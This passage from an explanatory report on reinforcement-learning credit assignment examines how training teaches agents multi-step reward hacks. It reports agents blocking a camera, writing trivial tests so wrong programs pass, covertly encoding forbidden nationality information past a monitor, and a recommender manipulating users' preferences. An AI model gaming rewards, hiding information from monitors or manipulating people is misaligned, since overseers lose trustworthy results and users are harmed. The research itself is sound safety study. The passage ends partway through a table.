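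In one test, agents trained on moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. This resembles the two-box fragments, because the end of one familiar task can be the start of another. With one box, a TD method based on Q-learning succeeded almost every time, whereas two Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the diagonal task than on their training tasks. But the TD method got worse as the number of boxes grew, and it never succeeded with four. Agents sometimes moved one box toward the final quarter too early, which created an arrangement that never occurred in training.

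In another test, agents trained with one of three boxes already in place and then had to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo methods also did well on this test. They have no explicit way to join episodes, so Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the network does it implicitly, by representing similar situations in similar ways. Larger value networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both TD and Monte Carlo methods, and network size mattered more than the choice between them.

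The credit of 0 for "block" is therefore exact only for Monte Carlo learning with a table. A neural network trained on whole-episode returns might give blocking a higher value because of what it learned elsewhere. These experiments show that agents can combine fragments of behaviour, but the tasks used simple grids and intended goals, so they did not test reward hacking.

### n-step returns and eligibility traces

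One-step TD learning and Monte Carlo learning are the two ends of a range. An n-step return adds up the next n rewards and then uses the value estimate for everything after them:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ).

With three-step returns, replaying the two-box exploit forward credits "block" with 1 on the first pass and 2 on the second. With five-step returns, it credits 2 on the first pass, as Monte Carlo does. Longer returns pass value back faster, but they make it harder to join fragments of experience. When the robot blocks the camera and then stops, the two-step return for "block" includes the decision to stop, so it is 0 no matter how valuable the blocked state is.

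An eligibility trace combines returns of different lengths by keeping a running record of recent states or actions that fades by a factor λ (lambda) at every step. When a TD error occurs, the update changes the estimates for everything in the trace, with weights of 1 for the current step, λ for the one before, λ² for the one before that, and so on. With discounting, the factor is γλ. The learner can keep the trace as one running total per parameter, so it needn't store the episode. Sutton named this method TD(λ). Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD learning, and setting it to 1 gives the same total update as Monte Carlo if the parameters change only at the end of the episode.

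Sutton compared different values of λ on a random walk. The walk started in the middle of a row of five states and moved left or right at random until it left the row. The learner had to predict where it would end. When Sutton replayed each set of ten walks until the estimates stopped changing, λ = 0 gave the most accurate predictions. When the learner saw each set only once, the best λ was about 0.3, because λ = 0 was too slow to pass the outcome back to earlier states. λ = 1 gave the worst results in both experiments.

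### Generalized advantage estimation

Schulman and colleagues applied the same weighting to the advantage. Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, calculates it as

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the estimate is the TD error at the current step. With λ = 1, the value estimates for later states cancel out, leaving the observed return minus V(sₜ), which is Monte Carlo credit with a baseline.

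Suppose a setup action leads to a reward of 1 fifty steps later, rewards aren't discounted, and the value function doesn't yet predict the reward. The whole reward appears as a TD error at the end of the delay. With λ = 0.95, the setup action directly receives 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of that error. The remaining 92% can reach it only through the value estimate.

As training continues, the value function predicts the reward earlier, so the TD error moves closer to the setup. Its weight is about 0.60 if the estimate rises ten steps after the setup, and 1 if the estimate rises as soon as the agent completes the setup. A λ below 1 therefore delays credit for a distant setup but does not necessarily reduce it permanently.

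Schulman and colleagues point out that discounting with a γ below 1 biases the update even when the value estimates are perfect, while a λ below 1 adds bias only when they are inaccurate. In their experiments, which included teaching simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to run, the best λ was much lower than the best γ.

### Wrong estimates and hidden information

Bootstrapping reduces noise but can introduce bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the more serious problem because more data reduces noise, but a biased method may settle on a poor policy however much data it has. If the value function doesn't yet reflect the extra reward that follows from blocking a camera, one-step learning gives that setup no credit. If the value function wrongly assigns a high value to a useless state, one-step learning reinforces the actions that lead to it.

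Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it takes the maximum over noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one is too high three-quarters of the time, so the larger estimate averages 0.5. A state with many poorly tested actions can look valuable just because of this bias, and Q-learning may then reinforce a setup for an exploit that doesn't exist. Further experience usually corrects the mistake, but the agent uses up some of its exploration in the process.

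Neural networks can also make bootstrapping unstable, because an update to one state's estimate changes others. For example, a value function with a single parameter w might estimate one state at w and the next at 2w, although both are worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the target for the first state is 1.8w, so an update raises w, which raises the target again. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so repeating only this update 100 times makes w about 2,200 times its starting value. Data from the second state would pull the estimate down, but off-policy training may not include enough of it. *Q-Learning* warns that the method may not converge without a table of values. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, Monte Carlo estimation avoids this kind of divergence but is often much less efficient.

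Bootstrapping also fails when the agent can't observe what the setup changed. Suppose the robot can block the camera before going to the hole or go there directly, but can't tell afterwards whether the camera is blocked. If it blocks the camera on one visit in ten, the return from the hole is 2 on that visit and 1 on the other nine, for an average of 1.1. One-step TD learning assigns both opening actions a value of 1.1, so the robot has no reason to prefer blocking. Monte Carlo assigns 2 to blocking and 1 to going directly. Sutton describes the same weakness in the board game, where TD learning could do worse than learning from the outcome if the usually losing position always led to a win when the player arrived from the unfamiliar one.

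A language-model agent can reduce this problem by keeping the whole conversation in its state, because the conversation includes the point 50 turns ago when it weakened a test. But two long conversations are almost never identical, so they can't be joined exactly, and the value function has to detect that they led to similar situations. Some changes may not appear in the conversation at all. Of the 42 papers Zhang's survey examined in full, only 10 propose methods that explicitly address partial observability.

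### What language-model training uses

Many current methods for training language-model agents, including GRPO, don't bootstrap. PPO normally uses GAE to calculate advantages from its learned value function, or critic. Zhang notes that PPO's critic gave early language-model training a separate baseline for each token, although researchers still dispute how good those baselines were.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave out the critic in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* because it requires a second large model, can make training unstable, and gives badly biased estimates on long tasks with few rewards. Those are also the tasks where a good critic would help most in identifying a setup action.

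Suppose a coding agent has a 20% chance of passing at the start and a 90% chance after it weakens a test at turn 5. If it passes, an accurate critic with no discount and λ = 0 gives turn 5 an advantage of 0.7, and the advantages of the other turns add up to 0.1. A method that subtracts only the average reward at the start gives every turn an advantage of 0.8. Both methods reinforce weakening the test, but only the critic gives that turn more credit than the others. Tan and colleagues identify this fixed starting baseline as a weakness of GRPO and propose a method that uses hindsight instead of a critic.

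The length of a step matters too. In the SWE-bench setup described earlier, agents averaged roughly 2,000 tokens per turn. If GAE treats each token as a step and λ is 0.95, the direct weight falls below one in a million after about 270 tokens. Credit for a setup in an earlier turn would then depend almost entirely on the critic. With λ = 1, PPO passes the final reward directly to every token and uses the critic only as a baseline.

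### Which setups each method learns sooner

In the table, each method starts with value estimates that don't reflect the exploit, except where the agent is described as already knowing a state's value.

| Situation | Method that credits the setup sooner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes the exploit once, and training uses the record once in forward order | Monte Carlo | It credits "block" with 2, while one-step Q-learning credits it with 0 |
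| The setup and the exploit occur in different episodes that share a state | Q-learning | It can pass value through the shared state |
| The agent often stops before finishing the exploit | Q-learning, once the agent has tried every step | It values the best known continuation, not the agent's average performance |
| A new setup leads to a state whose high value the agent already knows | TD learning | It can credit the setup after one step, without noise from the rest of the episode |
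| The agent can't observe what the setup changed | Monte Carlo | It uses the final return, which still reflects the change |

GAE with a high λ can credit every step of an exploit the first time the agent completes it, and the credit becomes more accurate as the critic improves. But GAE estimates how well the current policy performs, so unlike Q-learning, it assigns a setup less value if the agent often fails to finish the exploit. GRPO has no critic to carry value between episodes, so a setup gains credit from a later exploit only when both occur in the same attempt, unless the model generalizes from related behaviour.

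## What happens when later reward is kept from the setup step

Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods both carry later reward back to a setup action. If an agent learns a setup-then-exploit strategy through this backward credit, removing the credit should stop it from learning the strategy, even with the same model, task and rewards. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in January 2025. Their training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), reinforces each step only for its own reward and for an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be.

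### How MONA changes the credit

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action a in state s is the one that maximizes

r(s, a) + E[v(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and v(s′) is its value. A purely myopic, or short-sighted, method drops the second term, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0. MONA puts an approval reward in its place and maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the episode. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, but it must not base its estimate on what happened after the action.

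To train a neural network this way, Farquhar and colleagues collect complete episodes, split them into single-step episodes and apply the usual policy-gradient update. The agent still acts through the whole episode, but training multiplies each action's gradient by a different number. For a completed two-box exploit, ordinary training uses the returns 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Myopic training without approval uses the rewards 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, so blocking the camera earns 0, while honest delivery earns 1.

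Myopia alone would also stop the robot from learning to fetch the trolley, because that has an immediate reward of 0. Approval can distinguish fetching the trolley from blocking the camera. An overseer who knows what a trolley is for might give fetching it an approval of 2, which is more than the reward of 1 for dropping a single box by hand. The same overseer would see no use in putting a box in front of the camera and give that 0. The overseer doesn't need to recognize that blocking the camera is sabotage, but a designer who wanted to penalize it under ordinary training would. If an overseer mistakenly gave blocking the camera an approval of more than 1, the robot would learn to do it.

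MONA's objective has almost the same form as the temporal-difference target, r + γV(s′), but its second term is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be. A temporal-difference learner fits V to the rewards that followed similar states, so V comes to include the value of an exploit. The overseer has to make its prediction without that feedback.

### The control-incentive theorem

Farquhar and colleagues express the difference as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. One node is the agent's decision, and some others are utilities, which training maximizes. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity X if it could obtain more utility by controlling X directly. Tom Everitt and others had earlier proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from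 the decision through X to a utility.

According to the theorem, an ordinary agent choosing the action aᵢ at step i has a control incentive on every state and reward from that step to the last. A MONA agent has a control incentive only on the state that the action directly affects (sᵢ) and on the rewards rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ.

The proof traces the paths. In ordinary training, every later reward rⱼ is a utility, and the path

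aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

reaches it through all the states in between. In MONA, the only utilities for this decision are rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ, and the paths to them are aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴵᵢ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴬᵢ. The action still affects later states, but no arrow leads from those states back to either utility, so the diagram gives the agent no reason to control them.

The agent does have an incentive to influence rᴬᵢ, and could do so, for example, by making a useless action look promising to the overseer. The theorem also treats each action as a separate decision, but in practice one network usually takes all of them. An update for the second step changes parameters that the first step also uses, and the diagram can't show whether an exploit might spread that way.

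### Two experiments with identical rewards

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on two language-model tasks, each with two steps per episode. They trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same rewards for both. Only ordinary reinforcement learning passed the second step's reward back to the first.

In the coding task, the agent wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. A frozen copy of the model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests together covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was mainly the share of these tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test reward had a weight of only 0.1 compared with the program reward.

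Suppose the judge gives both thorough and trivial tests a perfect score of 1, but the agent's program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and the trivial tests with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. MONA credits both with 0.1, so it gives the agent no reason to make its tests either easier or more thorough. Giving the test reward more weight would not have removed the exploit, because trivial tests can be perfectly valid and correct.

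Over ten training runs per method, ordinary training reached higher measured reward but did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The change began before it was obvious in the training curves. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better programs, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of each word in a string, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

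By about step 500, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. A correct sorting program would also have passed, but the length penalty of 0.002 per character gave the shorter, wrong program 0.016 more reward. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent sorted the list correctly and kept improving throughout training.

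In the loan task, the agent rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewrite. The decision earned 1 if it matched the label in the data and −1 if it didn't. The researchers had constructed the labels to match nationality every time and the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A frozen model monitored the rewrite and penalized any reference to nationality.

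In all five runs, the ordinary agent scored above 0.4, while the MONA agent reached roughly 0.4. The monitor didn't noticeably penalize either agent. To test whether nationality was causing the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept everything else, including the label, the same. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. Under ordinary training, the agent had learned to pass on forbidden information in the first step and use it in the second.

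In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent received more reward for mentioning nationality openly. The ordinary agent still hid the information and used it, so pressure from the monitor was not needed to produce the hidden signal. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

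### Whether the loan exploit needed coordination

The earlier comparison with a frozen decision-maker suggested that the two steps of the loan exploit were uncoordinated at first and became coordinated later. To measure this coordination, Farquhar and colleagues subtracted the frozen decision-maker's score from the agent's and divided the result by the agent's score. If the agent scored 0.4 and the frozen decision-maker 0.2 on the same rewrites, the agent's advantage would be 50%.

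Under ordinary training, the advantage rose to about the MONA agent's level of around 50%. The conclusion that the ordinary agent learned an exploit rests on both this rise and the evidence that nationality was driving its decisions. A large advantage alone isn't enough, because the MONA agent also had one, and its rewrites were neutral and it learned to make good decisions from them in the second step.

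The early exploit barely meets the definition of a multi-step reward hack, because it worked without the model having to learn anything at the second step. But it still depended on backward credit. Ordinary training passed the decision's reward back to the rewrite, whereas under MONA the rewrite earned nothing for influencing the decision.

### When approval comes from outcomes

One way to automate approval is to let a frozen model finish the episode and use the reward it obtains as the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. The frozen model read the agent's rewrite and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the rewrite. The agent still trained on one step at a time, but the exploit returned, and changing the applicant's nationality again changed the decisions.

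The proof for MONA requires approval to be independent of later states. When the overseer calculates approval from a completed episode, the diagram gains a path from the rewrite to the frozen model's decision, then to the reward, and then to the approval. The optimizer still looks only one step ahead, but the number it maximizes now includes the later reward. The agent can no longer coordinate with its own future actions, but it can learn to influence the frozen model.

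The same problem affects other sources of approval to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues rank six of them from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at its approval | What training can reinforce |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer complete the task personally | Only steps in plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next | Steps whose usefulness the overseer can see |
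| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market | Exploits that the predictor foresees but doesn't report |
| Completes the episode in a simulator or the real environment and uses the reward | Exploits that the agent can nudge the overseer into finishing |
| Lets the agent complete the episode in a simulator | Almost anything ordinary training would, except exploits that depend on details missing from the simulator |
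| Lets the agent complete the real episode and uses the final reward | Everything ordinary training would |

The main experiments used the second kind. The loan experiment with a frozen decision-maker resembles the fourth. In the prediction-market case, traders might notice that a rewrite includes nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the rewrite without knowing why. So a forecaster who is good at predicting measured reward, and has no reason to care how the agent earns it, can bring the exploit back without anyone observing an outcome.

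### How much the comparison establishes

Because the rewards were identical, the experiments are strong evidence that backward credit caused the exploits in these two tasks. Farquhar and colleagues also confirmed that agents trained with each method tried multi-step hacks, so the difference wasn't simply that the MONA agents never came across them. In their camera gridworld, MONA trained the exploit out of an agent that always used it at first.

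Crediting the setup step with later reward wasn't enough on its own to produce multi-step hacking. In early versions of the coding task, the model tried hacks so rarely that both methods produced safe policies. The researchers designed the final tasks to bring out multi-step hacking, so the results don't measure how often it would arise in ordinary use.

The coding experiment also used an unusual prompt, which told Gemini that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Farquhar and colleagues did this because Gemini was already so good at such problems that further training would barely have improved it. They believe the prompt affected exploration in subtle ways. They also report that without such a prompt, ordinary training still led to the exploit, while the MONA agent avoided it but learned nothing new. The prompt therefore casts more doubt on the evidence that MONA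 improves an agent's abilities than on the evidence about the exploit.

Both tasks also had only two steps. The final step had an informative reward of its own, so only the first step needed approval. An agent that works for 100 turns and gets a single reward at the end would need approval for the other 99. These experiments don't show whether an overseer could provide useful approval for that many turns.

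MONA still reinforces each action for its immediate reward, so it does not prevent single-action exploits, such as writing a program that just lists the expected answers to its tests. It can also reinforce a setup step that itself earns a high immediate reward.

### The cost in capability

Withholding later reward also withholds information about which strategies work. How much an agent loses depends on how the overseer sets approval. Suppose an expert follows policy π, and the overseer sets approval to the expected return if the expert took over after the agent's action. MONA then chooses the action with the highest r(s, a) + E[v_π(s′)], which is q_π(s, a) by definition. Choosing actions this way in every state is a standard method of policy improvement, and the resulting policy always does at least as well as the expert. If π is optimal, MONA finds an optimal policy too.

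These guarantees concern the measured reward, though, and the exploit is the best policy for the two-box reward. An overseer who calculated approval from that policy would give blocking the camera an approval of 2. Approval protects against the exploit only if the overseer has in mind a plan other than the one that maximizes measured reward, so the agent has to give up some measured reward to be safe.

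Withholding later reward can also keep an agent from learning a better strategy. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with MONA to learn AlphaGo's 37th move, because the move's value surprised the human experts who would have had to approve it. They proposed MONA mainly for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could usually detect and correct those systems' hacks.

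A later extension, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), tried to replace perfect approval with approval that a model had learned. It first confirmed the gridworld results using the original researchers' released data. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With perfect approval, the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. This check of the published figures did not independently repeat the original training runs or cover the language-model tasks.

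Heath then trained two classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Most configurations had a single run of 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The second classifier also penalized hacking directly, so the experiment did not test MONA's central claim, that the method works even when the overseer can't recognize a hack.

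### Ngo's objection

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that myopic training makes supervision much harder without a clear gain in safety. Under ordinary training, a supervisor only has to recognize a good outcome, and the algorithm identifies which actions led to it. Myopic training requires the supervisor to know in advance which actions are good.

Ngo supported the second half of the argument, about safety, with an equivalence. Let M(s, a) be any approval function. Ordinary training with the reward

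R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

has the same optimal policy as myopic training on M. In the two-box exploit, suppose the overseer gives the five actions approvals of 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. With no discount, the formula turns these into rewards of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, which are exactly the original ones. Myopic training on those approvals would teach the same exploit as ordinary training on those rewards.

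Supporters of myopic training reply that the equivalence doesn't account for how people make mistakes. Counting every box is a small error in the two-box reward, and ordinary training turns it into a five-step plan. To teach the same plan through approval, the overseer would have to approve of blocking the camera, which has no obvious use. They think people are more likely to write a bad reward than to approve each step of a bad plan.

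Ngo answered that an overseer can train a capable agent only by forecasting outcomes accurately, and that such an overseer would approve whatever led to outcomes that looked good. The disagreement is about whether people can judge actions well without predicting and rating their consequences. Both sides can cite the loan task. The exploit returned when approval came from a completed decision, as Ngo's argument implies. With approval from a crude check for mentions of nationality, the agent avoided the exploit and still learned to make good decisions, but that task required very little foresight.

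Ngo also distinguished myopic (short-sighted) training from myopic thinking in an agent. An agent may learn to plan far ahead because planning helps it choose actions the overseer will approve of. Supporters of myopic training largely accept this, and Farquhar and colleagues do not guarantee anything about an agent's goals. They warn that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Keeping later reward from a setup action removes one reason for an agent to learn it, but the agent may have learned other reasons elsewhere in training.

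## How the optimization horizon decides whether a setup pays

The optimization horizon is the number of steps over which reward counts when training reinforces an action. It is one step in MONA and runs to the end of the episode in ordinary training, with many possible settings in between. A setup gets credit from an exploit only if the exploit's reward falls within the horizon. A longer horizon usually makes exploits more attractive, but some are attractive only over a short one.

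### Four lengths that are easy to confuse

Suppose a coding agent weakens a test at turn 5 and passes at turn 60 because of it. Four separate settings affect how much credit turn 5 receives.

| Setting | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | How long the agent can act | With a limit of 50 turns, the agent never reaches the pass |
| Optimization horizon | How many steps of reward the update counts | With a horizon of 20 turns, turn 5 gets no credit for the pass |
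| Discount factor | How much each step of delay reduces a reward | With γ = 0.95, the pass counts for about 6% of its value at turn 5 |
| Step size | How much the agent does in one step | If ten turns make one step, only five steps separate the setup from the pass |

A designer can change the episode limit without changing the discount factor. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) limits episodes to 50 steps in a text game of household tasks and 30 steps in a simulated web shop. It also describes the discounted return that most step-by-step methods for language-model agents use. With that return, raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps would give an agent room for longer plans without changing how much value a reward loses per step of delay. Basic GRPO doesn't discount, so its optimization horizon is the whole episode.

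Step size and horizon partly substitute for each other. If the two-box robot's whole exploit counted as a single step, a horizon of one step would cover both boxes. Farquhar and colleagues note that most environments have a natural step, such as one turn of dialogue or one web request. They advise keeping each step safely shorter than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm.

The number of turns is also a poor measure of how much an agent has planned. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes whose only effects outside the agent were a renamed account and a message sent to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also turn a task of 20 operations into 80. A 20-turn cutoff therefore covers more of a plan as the agent gets more efficient.

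In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish tasks that fit in one context window, tasks that rely on surrounding software to carry information forward, and work that continues across sessions. Training on whole-episode returns can credit a setup in one session for an exploit in the next only if it treats both sessions as one episode.

### Cutoffs in the two-box example

Let M be the number of rewards each update counts, starting with the current one. A cutoff of M has the same effect on the choice at step 1 as an episode of M steps. Blocking the camera ties with delivery when M is 3 or 4 and beats it when M is 5 or more.

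This assumes that blocking has no reward of its own. Suppose M is 3 and blocking earns a bonus of 0.01. Blocking is now worth 1.01, so the robot blocks the camera. The three-step window moves forward with the robot, including the first box at step 2 and the second at step 4, so the robot completes all five steps. A cutoff limits how far ahead each decision counts reward, but an agent can still carry out a longer plan if every step looks worthwhile within its own window.

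### Discounting as a chance of stopping

With a discount factor γ, the first box is two steps away and the second is four steps away, so blocking returns γ² + γ⁴. The exploit beats delivery when

γ² + γ⁴ > 1.

The robot's chance p of continuing at each step had to meet the same condition, so the threshold is again 0.786.

The thresholds match because a discount reduces expected reward just as a chance of stopping does. With γ = 0.9, the first box counts as 0.81, and a 10% chance of stopping at each of two steps leaves an 81% chance of reaching it.

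If the robot continues with probability p and training also discounts by γ, the two effects multiply, and the exploit yields more reward than delivering when pγ exceeds 0.786. At γ = 0.9, p must exceed about 0.87, and at γ = 0.8, about 0.98. If γ is below 0.786, delivering yields more reward even for a robot that never stops by mistake. Practice raises p during training, but γ usually stays at the value the designer set.

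Discounting reduces the weight of distant rewards without excluding them. At γ = 0.5, the two-box exploit is worth 0.31. If the second box's reward were 13 instead of 1, the exploit would be worth 1.06 and would again be the better strategy. A cutoff of M = 4 would exclude the second box's reward, however large it was. Even discounts that look strict can allow long delays. A reward of 2 is worth more than an immediate reward of 1 for delays of up to 68 steps at γ = 0.99, and up to 692 steps at γ = 0.999.

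*Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) draws on a result by the mathematician David Blackwell to define a critical discount factor. At or above this value, the plan that maximizes discounted reward also maximizes total reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between a path with two rewards of 0.5 and a path with a reward of 0 followed by a reward of 2. The totals are 1 and 2, as in the two-box example, but the critical value is only 1/3 because the larger reward comes after a single step.

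A low discount factor (γ) can also prevent an agent from learning the intended task. Tessler and Mannor built a gridworld in which the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, except in a puddle, where the reward is −0.5 per step. When γ is below about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle and ends with a total reward of −11, while the best route gives −6.5.

In practice, engineers often choose γ to keep training stable. On a simulated hopping robot, Tessler and Mannor got the best results at about γ = 0.99. Lower values made the agent short-sighted, and higher values made learning unstable. When γ is kept low for stability, the limit this puts on exploits is accidental, and a training method that stays stable at higher values could remove it.

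A change to the reward could also undo the effect of a short horizon. Tessler and Mannor prove that for any γ above 0, some substitute reward ranks episodes in the same order as the original total. For the two-box exploit at γ = 0.5, multiplying the reward at step 3 by 4 and the reward at step 5 by 16 is enough. Discounting cancels these factors, so blocking is worth 2 again. Their method learns such a reward from the totals of past episodes, so it would let a short-horizon learner learn a distant exploit again. The proof does not hold at γ = 0, where later rewards do not count.

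### Three effects of a longer horizon

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study systems that can change the preferences of the people who rate them. Changing a user's preferences can be a setup action, because it may reduce reward at first and lead to higher ratings later. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether long or short horizons were safer, and Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects. They use a single horizon, H, for both how long the system acts and how far ahead it counts reward.

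A longer horizon allows every strategy that a shorter one does, plus strategies that need more steps. A system can't carry out a ten-step plan in a five-step interaction, so it can't discover during training that the plan works.

A longer horizon also gives a slow strategy time to make up for its initial loss. In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, who dislikes them. The first one gives a reward of −100 and turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, after which each one gives a reward of 100. Leaving Bob alone gives a reward of 10 per step.

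| Horizon H | Total from leaving Bob alone | Total from influencing Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

The system is able to influence Bob in a single step, but doing so earns more only from a horizon of three.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a user with two possible sets of preferences, when the system can cause a permanent switch from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the switch than it could without the switch, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes it. This is because the extra reward accumulates with every step and eventually exceeds the reward initially lost in causing the switch. For example, a gain of 0.01 per step would make up for an initial loss of 50 after 5,000 steps.

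The theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the gain never runs out. The two-box exploit doesn't meet the second condition because it ends when both boxes are gone. The theorem fits exploits that keep yielding reward, such as corrupting a metric that the system's future reward depends on.

A longer horizon can also have the opposite effect, by revealing a strategy's long-term harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts more engagement now but erodes the user's trust and lowers engagement later. A system with a one-step horizon always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. They note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon would make clickbait more attractive to the system.

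This effect occurs only if the setup's harm eventually lowers the measured reward. Suppose the two-box episode had a sixth step, at which an inspector found the blocked camera and deducted 3. The exploit would be the better strategy at M = 5, with a return of 2, but the worse one at M = 6, with a return of −1. In the original example, nobody inspects the camera, so a longer horizon adds no penalty. Likewise, weakening a test doesn't reduce a coding agent's return unless someone checks the program again and subtracts reward from the same episode.

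Carroll and colleagues list 12 ways a form of influence can become possible, optimal or suboptimal as the horizon grows. They expect many forms to start out impossible, become possible but unprofitable, and end up optimal. Others are optimal only at medium horizons, and a contrived example can switch between optimal and suboptimal any number of times. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

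The incentive to influence Bob also depends on when he rates the recommendation. If he rates it after it has changed him, influencing him earns 100 at a horizon of one step, while leaving him alone earns 10. A short horizon removes the incentive to prepare for later ratings, but the system can still gain by changing the person before they rate the current step.

### Camera Dropbox at different horizons

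Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon directly in Camera Dropbox, the gridworld behind the two-box example. The main version has a four-by-four grid and two boxes. The hole is in the bottom left corner, and the camera looks along the bottom row from the right. The agent gets +1 for each box in the hole and −0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The step penalty can't cancel the benefit of the exploit, because it totals at most 0.5 per episode and the second box adds 1.

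The researchers set the horizon by choosing M, the number of rounds of value iteration. All values started at 0, and after M rounds the agent chose the best action according to the updated values. M = 1 corresponds to MONA and M = 50 to ordinary reinforcement learning. For approval, the researchers used the value function of a policy that was optimal for the intended task, with random noise added in some versions.

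With perfect approval, the agent at M = 1 pushed in one box and left the camera alone. As M increased, it blocked the camera from more of its starting positions. With noisy approval, the agent failed more often at short horizons, so it needed a larger M to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, Farquhar and colleagues found a horizon at which the agent performed well without exploiting the camera.

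Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, because every action looks equally bad when no box is reachable within the horizon. But it exploited the camera less than an agent with very noisy approval did, perhaps because noise can make a useless state look valuable.

To make the exploit harder, the researchers replaced the two solid boxes with four partly see-through ones and varied how many it took to block the camera, from one to three. The more boxes the exploit required, the longer the horizon had to be for the agent to learn it. Enlarging the grid lengthened both the honest plan and the exploit, so both needed a longer horizon.

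These results suggest setting the horizon long enough for the intended plan but too short for the exploit. That works in Camera Dropbox because the honest plan is shorter. When cheating is quicker than honest work, as it often is in programming, any horizon long enough for the work also allows the exploit. Designers also usually don't know how long the shortest exploit is, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess.

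In the PPO experiment, where the agent had to learn from experience, ten trials each of ordinary training and MONA showed the same contrast. According to Heath, the published settings used γ = 1, so discounting did not shorten the ordinary agent's horizon. In the released data, the ordinary agent ended training with no useful result in only 0.7% of cases, so it had learned the exploit without losing the ability to move boxes.

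One experiment separates the effect of incentives from that of exploration by starting MONA training from a policy that always exploited the camera. The agent was already using the exploit, so a lack of exploration can't explain why it stopped. It learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch. The published curve is the best of three trials, but the other two were similar.

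Heath also tried horizons of one and four steps with learned approval, and none of those agents returned to frequent exploitation. The training runs were too short to show whether the four-step horizon was safe.

### When looking further ahead lowers the return

If the optimization is perfect, counting every reward in an episode leads to the plan with the highest return. Counting more of the rewards, but not all of them, can lead to a worse plan than counting fewer. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two three-step paths, where the rewards are 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower path. A one-step agent takes the upper path and gets a return of 91, while a two-step agent takes the lower path and gets −91.

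| Horizon M | Counted on the upper path | Counted on the lower path | Agent's choice | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
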